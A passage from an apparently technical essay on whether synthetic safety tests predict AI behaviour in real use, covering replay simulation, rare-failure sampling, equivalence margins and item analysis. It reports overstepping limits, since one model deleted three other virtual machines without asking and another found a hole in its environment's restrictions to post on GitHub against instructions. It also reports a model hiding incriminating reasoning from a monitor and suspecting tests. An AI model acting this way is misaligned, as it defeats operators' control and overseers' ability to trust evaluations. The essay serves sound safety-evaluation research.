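- A database of past calls and replies shows it what a tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services lets it look up what a request would have returned.

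The original record is less useful when the new model acts very differently from what was recorded, so the simulation may be least realistic where the new model's behaviour has changed most.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality, and most differences were small enough to be due to chance. This matters because a simulation can convince a judge and still give the wrong failure rates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more serious overreach than for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use. In one real case, Sol could not find three virtual machines it was supposed to delete, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking. The agreement between simulated and real behavior is good evidence for the method, although some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of Sol.

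In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), two models replayed the same 54,218 internal tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it may come from how misbehaviour was measured. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and the system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there.

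The replays also looked less like real work than the earlier test suggests. The judge mistook Astra's simulated sessions for real ones 42.6% of the time, though this judge was a newer model and may have been better at telling them apart. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions, which came from several models. Excluding tasks where either model expressed this suspicion did not shrink the gap between the two models, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

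### Failures too rare to sample

If a failure happens with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, np has to be about 3, so n has to be about 3/p. For a one-in-ten-million failure, that is the 30 million conversations mentioned earlier, about 23 times as many as Williams and colleagues analysed. Even then, a single case would not be enough to estimate the rate precisely.

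| Aim, for a failure that happens once in ten million conversations | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| See at least one case (95% chance) | 30 million |
| Estimate the rate with a standard error of 20% | 250 million |
| Detect that a new model fails twice as often (80% chance, 5% significance level) | About 235 million for each model |

Grader error is an even bigger obstacle. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, a sample of 30 million will produce about 3,000 false alarms and three real cases, and someone would have to read them all to find the real ones.

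The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues assumed it would find any kind that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. If so, finding nothing new in GPT-5.4 rules out only problems more common than about one in 35,000 conversations. In a product that handled 100 million conversations a day, a problem just below that rate would occur almost 3,000 times daily.

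Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a future remedy. An evaluator divides conversations into groups, samples the dangerous groups more heavily, and then corrects for having done so:

R = Σ wₖfₖ

Here wₖ is group k's share of real use, and fₖ is the failure rate within it. Suppose an agent comes across an administrator's password in one session in 1,000 and misuses it in one in 10,000 of those sessions. The overall rate is 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in ten million. A random sample of a million sessions would include about 1,000 with a password and would probably contain no misuse. But a sample of 30,000 sessions that all include a password would have a 95% chance of containing at least one case of misuse. A million such sessions would contain about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%.

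The evaluator has to know which situations are dangerous and still sample the others. If the agent also failed in some unforeseen way once in ten million sessions, an estimate based only on passwords would miss half the failures.

Finding a million real sessions with a password would mean searching about a billion sessions. An evaluator with too few could write or generate the rest. The evaluator could then estimate wₖ fairly easily by counting real sessions, and estimate fₖ from the stress test. Synthetic tests could therefore help to estimate the rate of a rare failure as well as show that it can happen. However, the model would have to misuse the password equally often in synthetic and real sessions. If it detected the synthetic ones and misused the password a tenth as often in them, the estimate of R would be ten times too low.

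### New uses and long conversations

A forecast also depends on people using the new model much as they used the old one. Usage stayed roughly the same from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, although failure rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations would have reduced their forecast errors.

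Replay is less able to predict failures when a model can do something earlier models could not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use by employees, it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. In one case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark it was working on asked for a submission on the public site GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its environment's restrictions and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up rather than keep trying, so their records could not show what happens after an hour of further attempts. A replay might have revealed the new model's persistence, but only if the evaluators had let it run for as long as it does in real use.

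OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows whole sessions. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were low-severity. Conversations selected because something went wrong are more useful for testing a safeguard than a random sample.

Deployment simulation also regenerates only one response. The older model wrote all the earlier replies in the prefix, so a replay cannot show how users would have reacted to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The source of the earlier replies also seemed to have a limited effect. When GPT-5.4 replayed GPT-5.2's conversations instead of its own, no rate changed by more than a factor of about 2.5.

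But these models were similar, and the graders scored only the last response. A new model might reinforce a user's delusion a little more with each of 50 replies. In a replay, it would write and be graded on only the 50th, following 49 replies from a model that had not done so.

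## What a decisive study would have to do

No published study appears to have fitted an invariance or DIF model to matched synthetic and real safety prompts. The nearest attempt is a check in an appendix to *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied whether models will translate, summarise or expand on harmful text that a user supplies. A language model had written the harmful texts, and the check tested whether that affected the results.

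Chu and colleagues had models without the usual safeguards rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, still judged 184 of the rewritten posts harmful. Nine models then performed nine tasks on both versions of those 184 posts. Vicuna had the largest gap. It produced harmful output on an average of 4.10 tasks for the original posts and 4.01 for the rewritten ones, a difference of about one percentage point. The nine models ranked in the same order on both versions. Chu and colleagues report no significant differences and conclude that synthetic data were suitable for their experiments.

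### Why finding no difference is not enough

The averages are close, but the paper does not name the statistical test or give an interval for any difference. Suppose, for illustration, that one model responds once to each version of the 184 posts, and that in 30 pairs only one of the two responses is safe, split evenly between the versions. The difference in failure rates is zero, with a standard error of √30/184, or 3.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about six points on either side of zero. The model could be almost six points safer on synthetic posts and still produce this result. A smaller study would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so failing to find one is weak evidence that two versions are equivalent.

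Using nine tasks for each post probably narrowed the real intervals, but by how much depends on how far the results varied between posts, which the paper does not report.

The way the researchers chose the pairs also favoured agreement. They used the Moderation API both to select which rewritten posts to keep and, later, to grade the models' responses. A translated or polished post resembles the original, so if the API flags both posts, it will probably flag both responses. The researchers dropped 16 posts because rewriting had changed whether the API flagged them, and those posts might have shown the largest differences.

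The comparison is also narrower than one between synthetic tests and real use. People wrote the original posts for a forum rather than a chatbot, and the researchers wrote the task instructions for both versions. The study therefore tests only whether it matters who wrote the attached text.

Other studies have some of the missing parts. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) gave 16 models 132 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but did not match the prompts across the two sources. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) had a model rewrite test prompts to look more like real use, so both versions were synthetic. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested HarmBench for differential item functioning (DIF), but compared models from different developers rather than synthetic and real inputs.

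| Study | Same request in both versions | One version from real AI use | Measures safety behaviour | Tests for DIF or invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Yes | No, forum posts | Yes | No |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Stewart and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dhar and colleagues | Yes, translated | No | No | Yes |

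### Setting a margin in advance

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that two conditions differ by at least a set margin unless the data rule this out. The evaluator sets the margin in advance at the smallest difference that would matter in practice. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses the standard version, called two one-sided tests. At the usual 5% level, the conditions count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely inside the margin.

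In the invented example, the 90% interval extends 4.9 points in each direction. A study with a margin of five points would pass if the 30 disagreements split evenly, as they do here, but fail if they split 16 to 14.

The margin needs a justification that does not depend on the results. The translation study chose three points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because this was only about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead calculates the smallest margin that its data would pass, and acknowledges that this only rules out larger effects and does not establish equivalence. For a safety test, the margin could come from the release decision. If a developer will accept a failure rate of up to 3% and a model fails on 1% of synthetic prompts, the margin can be at most two percentage points.

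A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether models performed equivalently in both languages, within a margin of ten percentage points. All 12 models that scored above the floor passed, although a conventional test found a significant difference for four of them, none larger than 4.8 points. A ten-point margin would be far too wide for many safety tests, since it would treat failure rates of 2% and 11% as equivalent.

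The number of pairs needed depends on how often the two versions disagree. For an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, it is approximately:

n = 8.6 × d / m²

Here d is the share of pairs that disagree and m is the margin. If 16% of pairs disagree, as in the example, a study needs about 560 pairs for a margin of five points, about 3,500 for two points, and about 14,000 for one point.

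*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a similar formula with 6.2 in place of 8.6. The resulting sample sizes give only about a 60% chance of passing, not the 80% Singh reports, because the interval has to stay inside the margin at both ends. Reaching 80% requires samples almost 40% larger than the published ones.

For rare failures, the margin should be a ratio. If failures occur independently, showing that the failure rates on synthetic and real inputs differ by less than a factor of 1.5 takes about 100 failures on each version. That requires about 5,000 responses to each version if the failure rate is 2%, and about a million if it is one in 10,000.

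Equal averages can also hide many changes in individual responses. Developers often describe compressed models, which cost less to run, as equivalent to the originals. Singh found 145 comparisons in which the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these it answered different questions correctly. Singh also audited 16 published claims of equivalence and found that none was based on a maximum acceptable difference set in advance.

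A study of matched prompts should report the average shift between the real and synthetic versions and how much that shift varies from pair to pair. It also needs to run each prompt more than once. If two runs of the same real prompt disagree 12% of the time, and the real and synthetic versions disagree 16% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from variation between runs rather than from rewriting.

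### Prompts as a sample

An evaluator who tests 200 pairs wants to draw a conclusion about requests outside that set. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized language researchers for treating the few words in an experiment as if they were the whole language, a criticism much like the one Brunswik had made of psychology. A result could be highly significant across people and still disappear with a different set of words. In 2012, Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny made the same argument about social psychology, where an experiment might use only a few photographs of faces. They recommended statistical models that treat both the participants and the materials as random samples.

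For matched prompts, this means splitting the variation in the shift into three parts. If every model answers both versions of every pair, the variance of the average shift is:

variance = U/I + V/M + E/(I × M)

There are I pairs and M models. U is the variance in the shift across pairs, V is its variance across models, and E is the remaining variance, including chance variation between runs.

Suppose the standard deviations are 20 percentage points between pairs, 5 between models and 35 for everything else. With 200 pairs and 60 models, the standard error of the average shift is about 1.6 points. Treating all 12,000 comparisons as independent would give 0.4 points, and an analyst who did so might report a shift that came only from the choice of prompts. Testing ten times as many models would reduce the true standard error only to 1.4 points, and using ten times as many pairs would reduce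 it to 0.8.

The real prompts should be a random sample from a defined source, such as a month of requests about medication. Prompts that every model handles safely provide no information about differential item functioning (DIF), so the evaluator should use stratified sampling to include a larger share of difficult prompts.

### Families of prompts

The synthetic versions should come from the process that test authors use. If a model rewrites a real post, as in the 4chan comparison, the new version may keep details that a test author would never have thought of. A fairer method is to give the author only a short description of the request, such as "asks how to read a partner's messages".

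The study would need more than one synthetic version of each real request, because two test authors could write the same request very differently. If the real version is harder than a single synthetic one, the evaluator cannot tell whether synthetic and real prompts differ in general or whether the gap comes only from one author's wording.

Educational testing had a similar problem when researchers began to generate exam questions automatically. A template such as "A train travels x kilometres in y hours" can produce hundreds of questions, too many to try out individually on students. In 2003, Cees Glas and Wim van der Linden published a model for such families of "item clones". Each question has its own difficulty and discrimination, but these vary around an average for its family. Once analysts have estimated the family's average and spread, they can use new questions from it without trying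 out every one.

An evaluator could group several synthetic and several real versions of each request into a family. Suppose the synthetic versions in one family have an average difficulty of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A real version with a difficulty of 0.4 would fall within their usual range, while one with a difficulty of 2.0 would be 3.6 standard deviations above their average. If real versions were consistently harder across many families, the difference would be due to their source rather than one author's wording.

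Exams also moved from paper to computers, and researchers gave the same questions in both forms to check whether scores remained comparable. In 1993, Alan Mead and Fritz Drasgow combined the results of many such studies. After correction for measurement error, paper and computer scores correlated at 0.97 on tests that gave most people enough time, but at only 0.72 on speed tests. Turning pages and marking answers takes a different amount of time from pressing keys, so on a speed test the change of equipment also changed the task.

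A single harmful question may work almost as well in a test as in a real product, while an agent's task may depend much more on its surroundings. Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits with the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions, then compared the audits with the original sessions. The tested models could still usually tell which was real. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, no single method got the audits rated as more realistic than the original sessions in even 20% of comparisons. The experiment measured realism, not safety, but it shows that starting with a real request does not make the rest of a test realistic.

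A decisive study would vary who writes the prompts separately from the environment they run in. It would run both real and synthetic prompts in a bare test set-up and in a copy of the product. If models behaved differently only when the environment changed, rewriting the prompts would not bring test results closer to behaviour in real use.

Matched pairs also leave out differences in what people ask about. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared synthetic questions with real ones about topics such as class schedules and exam deadlines. The real questions concentrated on a few pages, so a system that always returned the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the synthetic ones. Nearly half of the real questions needed live information or a refusal, which standard synthetic tests do not cover. Evaluators should report the share of real requests with no synthetic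 counterpart alongside the results from matched pairs.

### Few models, many of them related

A DIF analysis of an exam can use data from thousands of students. Spagliardi and colleagues had between 29 and 82 models for each of their six safety benchmarks. Stewart and colleagues had 81, including 21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. They point out that models from one developer share training methods, so they are not independent test-takers.

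The loss of information can be large. If n models fall into groups of k, with a correlation of r within each group, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent models. Sixty models from 12 developers, with five from each and a correlation of 0.5, would provide only as much as 20 independent models. Evaluators can check how much one developer affects the results by repeating the analysis without its models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) did this with 122 models on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, and the estimates of difficulty and discrimination stayed fairly stable. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, however, and developers may differ more in how they train models to refuse.

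Small samples also produce unstable estimates, especially of discrimination. If an item happens to separate the safer models perfectly from the less safe ones, its discrimination has no finite best estimate. To measure this instability, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fit each separately. They chose the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second.

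| Benchmark | Discrimination kept without regularisation | Discrimination kept with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Regularisation pulls extreme estimates towards typical values. Without it, an evaluator who picked the synthetic prompts that seemed to discriminate best between models would find that their real versions discriminated much less, even if both versions worked identically. A comparison of synthetic and real prompts should therefore also report how much discrimination falls when prompts are picked using half of the models and retested, unchanged, on the other half.

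But regularisation can also hide DIF. Wallin and Huang describe a method that assumes most shifts are small, without requiring any particular item to have none, and the analyst chooses how small. Suppose the shift estimated from the responses alone is 1.0 in log-odds for one prompt, with a standard error of 0.5. If the analyst assumes that shifts have a standard deviation of 0.1, the method will estimate this one at 0.04. If the assumed standard deviation is 1, the estimate will be 0.8. With so few models, the assumption can decide the result, so a study should fix it in advance and report the results under other values.

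The analysis also has to compare models on the right trait. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on a single HarmBench score, their main method flagged 13 of 398 items. When they used separate scores for ordinary requests, requests embedded in a longer text, and requests for copyrighted material, it flagged one. The copyright items may depend more on what a model has memorised than on its willingness to refuse. But Stewart and colleagues warn that separate scores can also hide real differences between developers.

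### Graders that treat the two versions differently

A difference between results on synthetic and real inputs can also come from the grader. Singh changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer from its response, and the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. In the 4chan study, the Moderation API agreed with human annotators on about 81% of the responses they checked, so its error rate could differ considerably between kinds of text.

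Suppose a model fails on 10% of both synthetic and real inputs. The grader catches 90% of the failures on the tidy synthetic inputs but only 60% on the real ones, and it wrongly flags 2% of safe responses in both. The measured failure rate would be 10.8% on synthetic inputs and 7.8% on real ones. The model would appear three points safer in real use, and a study with an equivalence margin of two points would wrongly conclude that the inputs were not equivalent.

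People can check a random sample of responses from each source to measure the grader's error rates on that source. The true failure rate is then (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate), which gives 10% for both sources in this example. With matched pairs, the evaluator can also show the grader a response to the synthetic version next to the real prompt, since both versions make the same request. If the verdict changes, the grader is reacting to the prompt. This check works best for single requests, because a response in a long conversation may refer to earlier messages.

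### Using private conversations

The developers with the most useful conversations cannot publish them. But Stewart and colleagues point out that their checks need only a record of which models passed which items, plus a grouping of the models. A developer could publish a table showing whether each model responded safely to each version in a pair, along with the pair's broad topic but none of the text. Outsiders could then repeat the DIF analysis, although they could not check whether the two versions really made the same request. An independent auditor with access to the conversations could check that for a sample of pairs.

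Getting enough models is harder. A company cannot easily send its users' conversations to a competitor's model, but it can run open-weight models on its own computers alongside its current and past models. Computing power is not the main obstacle. With 3,500 pairs and 60 models, running both versions of each pair once would take 420,000 responses, less than half as many as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' calibration would need for complete data on all 192 models.

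Dangerous requests are rare in public collections of conversations. *CG-Probes* (2026), a study of patients' questions at a Czech cancer centre, had the same problem with private data. About 97% of the questions in one of its high-urgency categories were synthetic because there were so few real ones. With only 90 real questions that clinicians had labelled, it could not show that real and synthetic questions were equivalent to within less than 0.18 on an agreement score with a maximum of 1. It may be hardest to show that synthetic requests are good enough for the kinds of request that matter most to safety.

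### Matching the evidence to the claim

Many claims about safety tests do not need a study this demanding.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model can behave this way | One failure that a person has confirmed, plus a check that the model did not treat the scene as fiction | The situation may never arise in real use |
| Model A is safer than model B in real use | Synthetic and real results for several pairs of models about as similar as A and B, with a realistic mix of requests | A may recognise tests more often than B |
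| A failure will become more common after release | The old and new models' responses to the same representative inputs in the same environment, plus a record of correct predictions for earlier releases | People may use the new model differently, or the test environment may suppress the failure |
| The failure rate in real use is 2% | A random sample of real inputs, or synthetic inputs that have passed an equivalence test and carry the right weights, with grader errors measured for each source | Some real requests may have no counterpart in the sample |
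| A model's response to a synthetic prompt predicts its response to a real one | Families of matched prompts, repeated runs, many models answering both versions, a DIF analysis, and a check on new pairs | The relation may not hold for the next model |
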